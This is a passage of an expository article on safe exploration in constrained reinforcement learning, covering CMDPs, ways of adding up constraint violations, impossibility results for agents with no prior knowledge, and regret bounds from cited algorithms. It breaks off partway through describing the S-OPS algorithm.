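# Safety during training and the quality of the final policy in constrained reinforcement learning without prior knowledge of the environment

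## What must the agent learn, and how are its safety and performance measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and a limit on how much cost the agent may accumulate. The agent must learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within the limit.

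Most of the successes of reinforcement learning have come in simulators, where a crash does no damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that training would have to move into the real world, because human behaviour and very complex systems are hard to simulate. A collision there does as much harm in the first hour of training as it does after training ends. Safe exploration means satisfying the constraint during training as well as afterwards. It is hardest for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, because the agent may only be able to learn that an action is unsafe by taking it. How much harm this causes, and how much performance is lost by reducing it, depends on how "safe" and "good" are defined, and researchers use several definitions of each.

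### A robot among hazards

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for research on safe exploration, provides a standard example. A small robot moves on a flat map, with one motor for turning and one for driving. It earns reward for approaching and reaching a goal area, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The map also contains hazards, circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not. Each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so the robot could spend an average of 25 steps per episode inside hazards. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so memorising one route does not help.

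The usual mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Following Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, with slightly different letters, a CMDP consists of:

- a set of states s (here the robot's position, speed and surroundings) and a set of actions a;
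- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state;
- a distribution of starting states, an episode length T and a cost limit b.

Running a policy π for one episode produces a return R, the sum of all rewards in the episode, and a cost-return C, the sum of all costs. Both vary from episode to episode under the same policy, because the starting layout, the transitions and the policy's own choices can all be random. The standard problem therefore concerns averages. Writing E for the average over many episodes under π, the agent must solve:

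maximise E[R] over all policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ b

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. One whose expected cost-return lies below b with room to spare is strictly feasible.

The best feasible policy in a constrained problem may have to be random. Suppose the limit on expected cost-return is 10 and the robot has only two routes. The short route cuts through hazards and has a cost of 20 and a return of 10. The detour has a cost of 0 and a return of 6. A robot that must always take the same route has to take the detour. A robot that chooses its route by tossing a fair coin before each episode has an expected cost-return of 10, exactly at the limit, and an expected return of 8, the highest a feasible policy can achieve. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that this can happen in CMDPs in general, whereas an ordinary decision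 process without constraints always has an optimal policy that involves no chance.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to simply subtract a penalty for hazards from the reward. First, nobody can tell before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields an unsafe robot, and too large a one may yield a robot that learns nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to meet safety requirements during training, even if the final policy avoids the hazards. A limit on cost can be stated in advance in the units of the harm itself, and reducing cost further below that limit brings no useful gain.

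The separation does not guarantee that the cost function is right. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent, just as a badly designed reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They acknowledge that this reply is a conjecture. Below, we assume the cost function is correct and examine only whether the agent keeps to the limit.

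### What "no prior knowledge" means

An agent without prior knowledge does not know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. It also has no known safe policy, no list of safe states or actions, no simulator and no data from earlier runs.

The agent knows which actions are available, the limit b, and the length of an episode. It observes its current state and, after each step, the reward and cost of what it has just done. But it has no information about the cost of an action it has not tried, and a single episode gives only a noisy estimate of the expected cost-return of the policy it followed. The agent therefore cannot check exactly whether a policy is feasible, as Efroni and colleagues point out, and can only build up an estimate.

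Theorists usually assume that a safe policy exists, which is easy to confuse with prior knowledge of the environment. Efroni and colleagues assume that at least one policy is feasible, since the task would otherwise be impossible, but the agent does not know which one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes the slightly stronger assumption that a strictly feasible policy exists. The Slater margin (ρ) is the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the limit. A large margin makes the problem easier, but the robot still does not know which way to turn on its first step.

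Efroni and colleagues also make a generous assumption in their episodic model, that the agent returns to the same starting state for every episode, whatever happened in the last one. For a real robot, somebody would have to pick it up and repair it after a crash. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in many applications an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

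### Three demands on safety

A designer may ask for a safe final policy, few violations during training, or no violations in any episode, and these requirements differ greatly in difficulty.

It is enough for the final policy to be safe when training takes place in an accurate simulator or a closed laboratory. The robot may drive through any number of hazards while it learns, as long as the final policy is feasible. Yang describes this as safety in the deployment phase, as opposed to the learning phase.

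When the goal is few violations during training, the agent may sometimes exceed the limit, but the total excess must stay small. Efroni and colleagues require this total to grow sublinearly, that is, more slowly than the number of episodes K. If it grows like √K, for example, then increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the total excess by only ten, so the average per episode falls by a factor of ten. The average shrinks towards zero, but the excess in early episodes may be large.

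An agent that must not violate the constraints in any episode has to be safe from the first episode of training. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) studies this requirement, under which the policy used in each episode must be feasible. A bound on total violation does not guarantee this. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove such bounds for an agent that must learn the structure of its environment, and they state that their results do not imply safety in each episode.

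The safety guarantees of published algorithms vary with the type of constraint. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 17 works on learning by interaction under a limit on expected total cost. Eleven have no theoretical safety guarantee, five guarantee safety only after convergence, and one, DOPE, also guarantees it during training. Zhou and colleagues class the work behind DOPE among those that assume a known set of safe actions. For constraints that must hold at every step, nine of the ten works listed in the survey guarantee safety during training. Such methods need a starting point, however. Yang gives the example of a known initial set of safe states, from which the agent gradually extends the region it considers safe.

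The survey dates from early 2024, but the division persists. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) still write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that common methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning. The guarantee for their own method, which they tested on a humanoid robot and a small drone, depends on whether the first policy is safe. If it is, then with high probability any later excess stays below a bound that they can calculate. If it is not, the excess decays towards that bound over time, so early violations still occur.

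### Kinds of constraint

The demands above concern when the constraint must hold, but we must also choose what it limits. If it limits only the average, individual episodes can go far over the limit. Suppose a robot spends no steps in hazards in nine episodes out of ten and 200 steps in the tenth. Its expected cost-return is 20, under the limit of 25, yet one episode in ten reaches eight times the limit.

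The main alternatives, in order of strictness for the same robot and b = 25, are these:

| Constraint | Condition | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | Single episodes may cost far more than 25 if others cost less |
| Tail of the total cost | The average of C over the worst share α of episodes is at most 25 | Bad episodes must themselves average 25 or less |
| Total cost with certainty | C ≤ 25 with probability 1 | No episode may cost more than 25 |
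| No unsafe step | c = 0 at every step, with probability 1 | The robot may never enter a hazard |

A policy that satisfies the condition in any row also satisfies the conditions in all the rows above it. The tail condition uses the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost-return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.1, the robot just described has a CVaR of 200 and fails this condition by a wide margin.

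A per-step limit is strict only if it is low. When each step costs 0 or 1, a limit of 1 forbids nothing, while a limit of 0 is the strictest constraint of all. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* shows that a per-step limit of 0 is a special case of the limit on expected total cost, b. If each unsafe step costs 1 and b = 0, the expected number of unsafe steps must be zero. Since the number of unsafe steps can't be negative, its average is zero only if the agent never takes one.

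Wachi and colleagues also show that keeping the total cost within a budget is equivalent to keeping each step's cost within what remains of that budget. For example, if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a robot with a total budget of 25 that has already used 24 can take only one more unsafe step.

Engineers often think in probabilities instead. A drone operator may want the chance of any collision during a flight to stay below 1 per cent. Mestres and colleagues emphasise that a limit on expected cost can imply such a condition but is not equivalent to it. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding the expected number to 0.01 also holds the probability to 1 per cent. But a low probability does not guarantee a low expected number. A robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of 100 and stays stuck there for 500 steps has a 1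 per cent chance of an unsafe episode but an expected cost-return of 5. Limiting the expected number instead of the probability is therefore safe but may be much too cautious.

Stricter constraints leave fewer policies to choose from. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward than constraints on averages. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers limits on total cost, visits to unsafe states and the cost of each step, and requires each to hold with probability 1 even while the agent learns. Unless stated otherwise, "the constraint" below means the limit on expected total cost.

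### Measures for experiments

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures for comparing algorithms. Final return is the average return of the policy at the end of training, and final cost is its average cost-return. The cost rate is the sum of costs over all of training divided by the number of steps.

In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 over episodes of 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. A run at or below this rate met the constraint on average across its episodes, but could still involve considerable harm. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run exactly at the limit would include 250,000 steps inside hazards or in other unsafe contact.

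The cost rate counts every cost, not only costs above the limit. Ray and colleagues justify this by arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They concede that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that very high costs early in training can have little effect on the rate if the run is very long.

None of these measures shows whether unsafe steps are consecutive. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 25 times in an episode, for one step each time, has the same cost-return as a robot that sits in a hazard for 25 consecutive steps. A later benchmark introduced the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to distinguish these cases. EMCC is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, as a share of the episode's length, averaged over episodes. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the first robot scores 0.1 per cent and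 the second 2.5 per cent. EMCC has to be read alongside the cost-return, because a robot that is unsafe on every second step also scores only 0.1 per cent, with a cost-return of 500.

### Regret and two ways to add up violations

Theorists follow the whole sequence of policies that the agent uses. Let R* be the expected return of the best feasible policy, and let Rₖ and Cₖ be the expected return and expected cost-return of the policy in episode k. Over K episodes, the main measures are:

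- regret: the sum of (R* − Rₖ), the reward lost in training compared with always using the best feasible policy;
- cancelling violation: the sum of (Cₖ − b), in which an episode below the limit makes up for one above it;
- cumulative positive violation: the sum of max(Cₖ − b, 0), in which safe episodes count as zero and cancel nothing.

The literature also calls cancelling violation "weak" or "soft" violation, and positive violation "strong" or "hard" violation. Positive violation is always at least as large as cancelling violation, so a bound on positive violation is the stronger result.

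The robot with two routes shows how much they can differ. Its cost limit is 10. Suppose that in training it alternates between the short route, which has a cost of 20, and the detour, which has a cost of 0. The violations alternate between +10 and −10, so they sum to zero after any even number of episodes, but every second episode exceeds the limit by 10. The best feasible policy has a reward of 8, the short route 10 and the detour 6, so the regret alternates between −2 and +2 and also sums to zero, and the robot appears to have behaved perfectly by both measures. Müller and colleagues make this point about alternating policies, so they also count only the positive part of the regret, which stops the extra reward from an unsafe episode from offsetting a poor one.

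Three training runs of 1,000 episodes, each with 1,000 steps and a limit of 10, make the comparison with the other measures clear:

| Expected cost-returns in training | Cost rate | Cancelling violation | Positive violation | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 and 0 in turn | 0.01 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 20 for 500 episodes, then 0 for 500 | 0.01 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

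Of the three measures that cover training, only positive violation separates the steady run from the other two. The final cost also differs, but it is higher for the steady run. None of the four measures separates the second run from the third.

Many practical algorithms can produce this cancellation because they use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the constraint is broken and falls while it is kept. When the robot drives unsafely, the weight grows until the robot turns cautious. The weight then shrinks, and the robot starts to take risks again. Müller and colleagues explain that the policies in the standard version of this method circle around the best solution without settling on it, so the cancellation comes from the algorithm's behaviour and not from a flaw in the analysis. The effect also appeared in their simulations in small environments, where the unmodified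 methods did not achieve sublinear positive violation but a version with an added stabilising term did.

Whether cancellation matters depends on the harm. If the constraint is a monthly electricity budget, low use on one day makes up for high use on another, and Zhou and colleagues describe the cancelling measure as the standard one for budgets and long-run averages. But a vehicle that hits a wall cannot undo the damage by driving too carefully in the next episode. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore do not call such behaviour safe in practical applications.

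Positive violation can also miss high-cost episodes, because it is calculated from each policy's expected cost-return. The robot that tosses a coin before each episode has an expected cost-return of 10 every time, so its positive violation is zero. Yet about half of its episodes have a cost-return of 20, just as in the alternating run. No way of adding up violations of an average can rule out these episodes. To do that, a designer has to change the constraint to a limit on the tail of the cost-return distribution or on the cost-return of every episode.

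### Why final results do not describe training

Many comparisons of algorithms report only the final policy's return and cost, but very different training histories can lead to the same policy. In the table above, the run that broke the limit for 500 episodes in a row finishes with a cost of 0, while the run that never broke it finishes with a cost of 10. A reader who saw only the final costs would wrongly conclude that the first run was safer during training.

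Some guarantees also hide violations during training. Müller and colleagues explain that the convergence proof for the standard Lagrangian methods applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies used during training at random and follows it. For the robot whose cost-return alternates between 20 and 0, the mixture has an expected cost-return of 10. This mixture, as the final policy, meets the limit even though half of the policies it draws from do not.

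Ray and colleagues tested two constrained algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, whose ranking depends on whether safety is measured during training or at the end. They averaged results over 18 environments and scaled them so that PPO, a widely used unconstrained algorithm, scores 1. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smaller final excess over the cost limit (0.018, against 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian) but the higher cost rate over training (0.265, against 0.245). With three runs per environment, gaps this small may be chance. The difference between the two measures is much larger. Both algorithms had a final excess about 98 per cent lower than PPO's, but over the whole of training they still incurred roughly a quarter of PPO's cost. Part of that cost was within the limit and so permitted, but the final figures cannot show how much.

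Theoretical results have the same gap when an algorithm explores with one policy and reports another. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the regret and cancelling violation of the reported policies grow like √K, where K is the number of rounds of learning. But the agent must also try random actions to learn about its environment, and in the real world these can cause collisions even if the reported policy is safe. When Zhou and colleagues count the random actions too, their best bound grows like K^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 100.

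## Why can an agent that knows nothing not be safe from the first episode?

An agent without prior knowledge has to choose its first action before it has observed any costs. If some actions are unsafe and the agent can't tell them from the safe ones, no method of choosing stays within the cost limit in every environment the agent might face. An example with two routes proves this.

### Two routes that look the same

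A robot can reach its goal by a left route or a right route. One route has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost-return is 0.4. The robot knows these numbers, which an agent without prior knowledge would not, but it does not know which route has the cost of 1.

Let p be the probability that the robot goes left in its first episode. The expected cost-return is p if the left route is costly and 1 − p if the right route is. These two values add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. To keep to the limit of 0.4 in both cases, the robot would need a p that is at most 0.4 and also at least 0.6, which is impossible. Tossing a fair coin gives the lowest worst-case expected cost-return, but this still exceeds the limit by 0.1 whichever route is costly.

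Many guarantees in this field only have to hold with high probability, but the robot cannot meet even this weaker requirement. An algorithm could choose p at random, for example by setting it to 0 or 1 with a coin toss. But the probability that p is at most 0.4 and the probability that p is at least 0.6 add up to at most 1. So in one of the two cases the algorithm starts with a feasible policy at most half the time, and it cannot guarantee safety from the first episode with 95 per cent confidence.

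A better algorithm would not help, because whatever an algorithm does in the first episode, some value of p describes it. Safe policies do exist. Always taking the zero-cost route gives a Slater margin of 0.4, the largest possible under this limit. The only obstacle is that the robot doesn't know which policies are safe.

The result depends on the limit and on the share of routes that are costly. With a limit of 0.5, tossing a coin would be feasible. With ten routes of which only one is costly, a random choice would have an expected cost of 0.1, well within the limit of 0.4. But the robot would have to know that only one is costly. If it knows only that at least one route is safe, the other nine may all be costly, and a random choice would then have an expected cost of 0.9.

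A known safe option also changes the result. Suppose the robot can stay where it is, at a cost it knows to be 0, and does so with probability 0.6, going left with probability 0.4. Its expected cost-return is then at most 0.4, whichever route is costly. After two or three episodes on average, it will have tried the left route and learned which one is costly. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, note that many real applications offer such a "do-nothing" policy. A parked robot has one, but a drone in mid-flight cannot safely switch off its motors. An agent that knows such a policy is safe already has prior knowledge of its environment.

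### The price of a guarantee in every round

The robot with two unknown routes cannot guarantee safety. An agent that already knows one safe action can guarantee it by always taking that action, but it may then learn nothing.

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that repeatedly faces the same tree of decisions, as when replaying a game, and receives a noisy reward and a noisy cost each time. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm that keeps the cost below the limit in every round with high probability has regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds, so its average reward doesn't converge to that of the best feasible policy, however long it trains. According to Stradi and colleagues, this holds even in simple bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions in a single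 state.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that an agent can avoid linear regret if the feasible strategy it knows in advance lies below the limit, but not if that strategy lies exactly on the limit.

A bandit with two actions shows why. The limit is again 0.4. The familiar action has a cost of exactly 0.4 and a reward of 0. The new action has a reward of 1, and its cost is 1 in some rounds and 0 in others. Its average cost is 0.3 in a mild world and 0.5 in a harsh one. Suppose an algorithm keeps to the limit in every round with at least 95 per cent probability in either world.

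1. In the harsh world, choosing the new action with probability q gives an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.1q, which is over the limit for any q above zero. So with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the algorithm never gives the new action any chance at all.
2. While it takes only the familiar action, the algorithm observes exactly the same kind of data in both worlds. It therefore behaves the same way in the mild world, and with a probability of at least 95 per cent it never tries the new action there either.
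3. In the mild world the best feasible policy takes the new action every time and earns 1 per round. The expected regret is therefore at least 950 after 1,000 rounds and at least 950,000 after a million.

This argument assumes that the agent learns the cost of an action only by taking it and cannot infer it from the costs of other actions. It also assumes that the limit applies to each round separately, that the familiar action's cost equals the limit, and that the guarantee must hold in both worlds.

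Changing one of these assumptions can be enough to avoid this conclusion. If the familiar action had a cost of 0.39, the agent could take the new action with a probability of about 0.016, or once in 61 rounds, and stay within the limit even if the new action had a cost of 1 every time. The algorithm that Stradi and colleagues propose starts by mixing a known safe policy with an untested one in this way, and its regret grows as the safe policy's margin below the limit shrinks. Alternatively, the designer can let the agent exceed the limit occasionally. Bernasconi and colleagues show that regret can grow sublinearly if the total violation is also allowed to grow sublinearly.

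For an algorithm that must keep to the limit in every episode, Stradi and colleagues therefore assume that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the agent knows this policy and its expected cost. They explain that the agent needs this knowledge for the first episodes, when it is still very uncertain about costs. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) still describes two such assumptions as necessary for any algorithm that must satisfy its constraints in every round.

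### Harm that the agent cannot undo

In the examples so far, a bad choice has spoiled only one episode. Suppose instead that the unsafe route ends in a ravine from which the robot cannot climb out, and that nobody returns it to the start. The robot earns a reward of 1 in every episode on the safe route and nothing in the ravine. If it goes left with probability p in the first episode, its expected regret over 1,000 episodes is 1,000p if the ravine is on the left and 1,000(1 − p) if it is on the right. Whatever p is, one of these is at least 500. The regret is linear in the number of episodes even though this robot has no constraint to obey, because once it is in the ravine it cannot use what it has learned.

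Much of the theory excludes irrecoverable mistakes by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Efroni and colleagues assume that every episode starts from the same state, which has a similar effect. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that ergodicity is a dangerous simplification, because an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in one that has them. By comparison, an algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse with another.

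In this setting, an agent lives one uninterrupted life. At each step it takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and the agent cannot rule out any of these in advance. A policy's value at a given moment is the expected average of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

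Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret, because it compares the agent only with what is still attainable. A robot at the bottom of the ravine meets it, since no other policy could do better from there. A year earlier, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had proved that their agent Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, meets the requirement if it does not become ever more farsighted.

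The 2020 theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven". Under this assumption, no course of action has a value approaching 1, so the agent can never secure near-maximal rewards forever, though it may still receive the maximal reward sometimes.

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. More exactly, take any plan that a program could specify and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. With probability 1, the agent carries out the plan in that situation infinitely often. Consider a robot that keeps coming to a railway line with no view of the track, and the one-step plan "drive across". The proof runs as follows:

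1. Suppose the robot drives across only four times in its whole life, although it comes to the line again and again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fifth crossing, after which every reward is maximal for ever.
3. The robot never makes a fifth crossing, so everything it observes is consistent with both environments.
4. In the imagined environment, the best value is 1 each time the robot stands at the line, because one more crossing would bring maximal rewards. The robot does not cross, and under "No Heaven" its own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount.
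5. The gap therefore never closes in the imagined environment. A program could simulate that environment, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

The same reasoning applies to any other number of crossings, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans by induction.

Suppose that each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that a train destroys the robot. Its chance of surviving is 37 per cent over 1,000 crossings, about 0.005 per cent over 10,000, and zero over infinitely many. The robot can escape destruction only if it stops crossing, for example because its wheels break or somebody locks it in a shed. The theorem therefore has two branches. With probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent will never again meet recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

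When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second branch incapacitation. They reason that a real-world agent must have lost much of its ability to act if it can no longer reach any situation in which it might be destroyed. They concede that the word does not suit every case, since nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. If the event is "the robot strikes a person", then the robot will eventually strike somebody unless it loses the ability to do so.

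Relaxing the definition helps little, because Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents whose value approaches the best attainable value only on average over time. For these agents, any given event either happens or stops being accessible at any regular frequency.

### Does an agent have to try everything?

The theorem concerns asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent to eventually become optimal in every computable environment. A designer may reasonably object that no real product, such as a delivery robot, has to meet that standard. Cohen and colleagues largely agree. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tried it, and he accepted that he might be missing something of enormous value. An agent that avoids an experiment because it looks dangerous gives up asymptotic optimality in the same way.

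Because of this caution, the agent may permanently miss a better policy. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether. In their simplified example, an agent of this kind has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to it always giving 0. The reward at each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the reward at the step before.

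At the start, there is a 25 per cent chance that the uncertain action already gives a reward. Trying it once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the action never gives a reward has risen to 102/103. Another attempt now has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps choosing the action that gives a reward of 0.5. If the uncertain action begins to give a reward at step 200, the agent will receive half the reward it could have received from then on. A more patient agent would keep trying for longer, but it would also stop eventually.

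Stopping was sensible given the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs came partly from its prior, and so does any protection from danger. An agent whose prior treats blind railway crossings as harmless would drive across without hesitation. Giving up asymptotic optimality therefore allows an agent to be cautious, but the agent still needs some way to know what to be cautious about. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor.

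The theorem is also limited in practice because it describes what happens eventually, without specifying when. A robot with a service life of ten years may be scrapped long before it has tried everything. The ravine example is more relevant to a training run of fixed length, since the robot may drive into the ravine in the first episode.

### How many trials does it take to show that a policy is safe?

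An agent that survives its first episodes still knows little about how safe it is. Stradi and colleagues estimate the cost of each action in each state from the average of the costs observed there, with a margin of error that depends on the number of visits N. For one constraint and costs between 0 and 1, the margin is

√(4 ln(K × states × actions / δ) / N), or 1 if that is smaller,

where K is the number of episodes and δ is the accepted chance that any of the margins is wrong. Take 10,000 episodes, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05. The margin stays at 1, the whole range of possible costs, until the agent has visited the state and taken the action 73 times. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 7,300 visits. For an action that the agent has never taken, the margin remains at 1 however much experience it has with other actions.

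Rare accidents are harder still. Suppose a policy fails in each trial with an unknown probability f, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the largest f that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The approximation is good when n is more than about 30. If a drone operator wants to show that a policy crashes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights, the drone must complete about 30,000 flights without a crash. Each of these flights exposes the drone and anyone beneath it to the risk the operator is trying to measure.

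| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence | Chance of at least one failure in that many trials if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 95% |

A short test is fairly safe to run but gives a weak bound on the failure rate. Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a crash. If that were the true rate, a test of this length would almost certainly include a crash, and would average three. Even a good policy can fail such a test. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a policy needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 585,000, nearly 60 times lower than the rate the test is meant to exclude.

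Learning makes the problem worse because the calculation assumes a fixed policy. Each policy update makes earlier trials weaker evidence about what the agent will do next. The simpler Safety Gym robots trained for 10,000 episodes, a third of the number needed to certify even a fixed policy at 1 failure in 10,000 episodes. Before the first episode, the agent has no data to rule out any failure rate.

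### Luck and harmless environments

An agent that knows nothing can still complete a training run without causing harm, by luck. If 20 robots each toss a coin to choose between two routes, one of which is harmful, and then avoid the harmful route once they have found it, about ten will complete their training without causing harm, even though all 20 used the same method. One harmless training run is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is safe, particularly if researchers report only the runs that went well.

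Some environments also contain nothing dangerous. In a warehouse with padded walls and no people, a robot that chooses its actions at random may stay within its safety limit from the first episode. The impossibility results do not rule this out, because they concern algorithms that must be safe in every environment of a given class. But the robot cannot tell in advance that it is in the padded warehouse. If its designer knows this and uses it to guarantee safety, the guarantee depends on prior knowledge of the environment.

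The harm can be small and brief. The robot with two routes exceeds its limit by 0.1 in one episode and never again. Stradi and colleagues prove a more general result for agents that start each episode afresh. If a strictly feasible policy exists but the agent does not know it, an algorithm can, with high probability, keep the cumulative positive violation below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. The violations occur in the opening episodes, while their algorithm searches for such a policy.

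## How much performance does safe training cost, given what the agent knows?

An agent that knows no safe policy and must stay within the safety limit in every episode cannot, in general, avoid regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes, K. If the designer tolerates some violations, or gives the agent a policy that stays strictly below the limit, regret can instead grow in proportion to √K. In these cases, safe training delays good performance but does not prevent it, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how far below the limit a safe policy can stay.

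### Three levels of knowledge

Stradi and colleagues analyse three cases for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, differing in what is known about safe policies. In all three, costs and transitions follow fixed but unknown probabilities, while rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) later improved the regret bound for an agent that knows a safe policy.

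The table combines the two papers' bounds. It applies to margins below 1 and leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps. Each bound holds with high probability.

| Safe policies | Cumulative positive violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A feasible policy exists, but the agent does not know one | √K | √K |
| A strictly feasible policy exists, but the agent does not know one | 1/ρ⁴, however long training lasts | √K/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |
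| The agent knows a strictly feasible policy | 0 | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

As before, ρ is the Slater margin. The baseline margin d is the amount by which the known baseline policy stays under the limit. Since the baseline is a policy, d is never larger than ρ.

The regret bound does not depend on any margin if the agent may exceed the limit by a total of order √K, but it grows as the margins shrink if the total violation must be zero or bounded by a constant.

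### Learning when no safe policy is known

SV-OPS, Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for the first row, assumes that each cost is at the bottom of its plausible range and considers every policy that would then be feasible. With high probability, this set always contains all the truly feasible policies, including the best one, so the agent never loses reward by excluding it. The set also contains some unsafe policies at first, but they drop out as the margins of error shrink.

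The violation grows like √K because each margin of error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N after N visits. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + ... is about 199 after 10,000 terms and about 1,999 after a million. A hundred times as many episodes therefore produce about ten times as much total error, and the agent may exceed the limit by a comparable amount.

CV-OPS, the algorithm for the second row, searches for a strictly feasible policy with two learning procedures that work against each other. One chooses policies that reduce the cost, and the other puts more weight on whichever constraint the agent is violating most. The search ends when the observed costs have stayed so far below the limits that chance is unlikely to explain it. CV-OPS then uses a random mixture of the policies from the search as its baseline. With high probability, the mixture has a margin of at least ρ/2 and the agent commits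 no further violations.

The search lasts at most about 1/ρ⁴ episodes, so halving ρ multiplies the bound by 16. Stradi and colleagues note that a learning procedure with a slightly better regret guarantee would reduce the bound to 1/ρ².

A constant bound can still be very large. For episodes of 10 steps, a Slater margin of 1 and a confidence parameter δ of 0.05, the bound that Stradi and colleagues prove allows a search of more than four billion episodes. Worst-case bounds are often loose, and a real search could be far shorter. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a training run of a million episodes, since the search could last the whole run.

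### Mixing an untested policy with a safe one

An agent that knows a strictly feasible policy can explore from the first episode without exceeding the limit on expected cost. S-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues designed for this case, does so by choosing at random between the baseline and an untested candidate policy. It repeats the following steps in each episode:

1. The agent updates its estimates of costs and transition probabilities, along with their margins of error.
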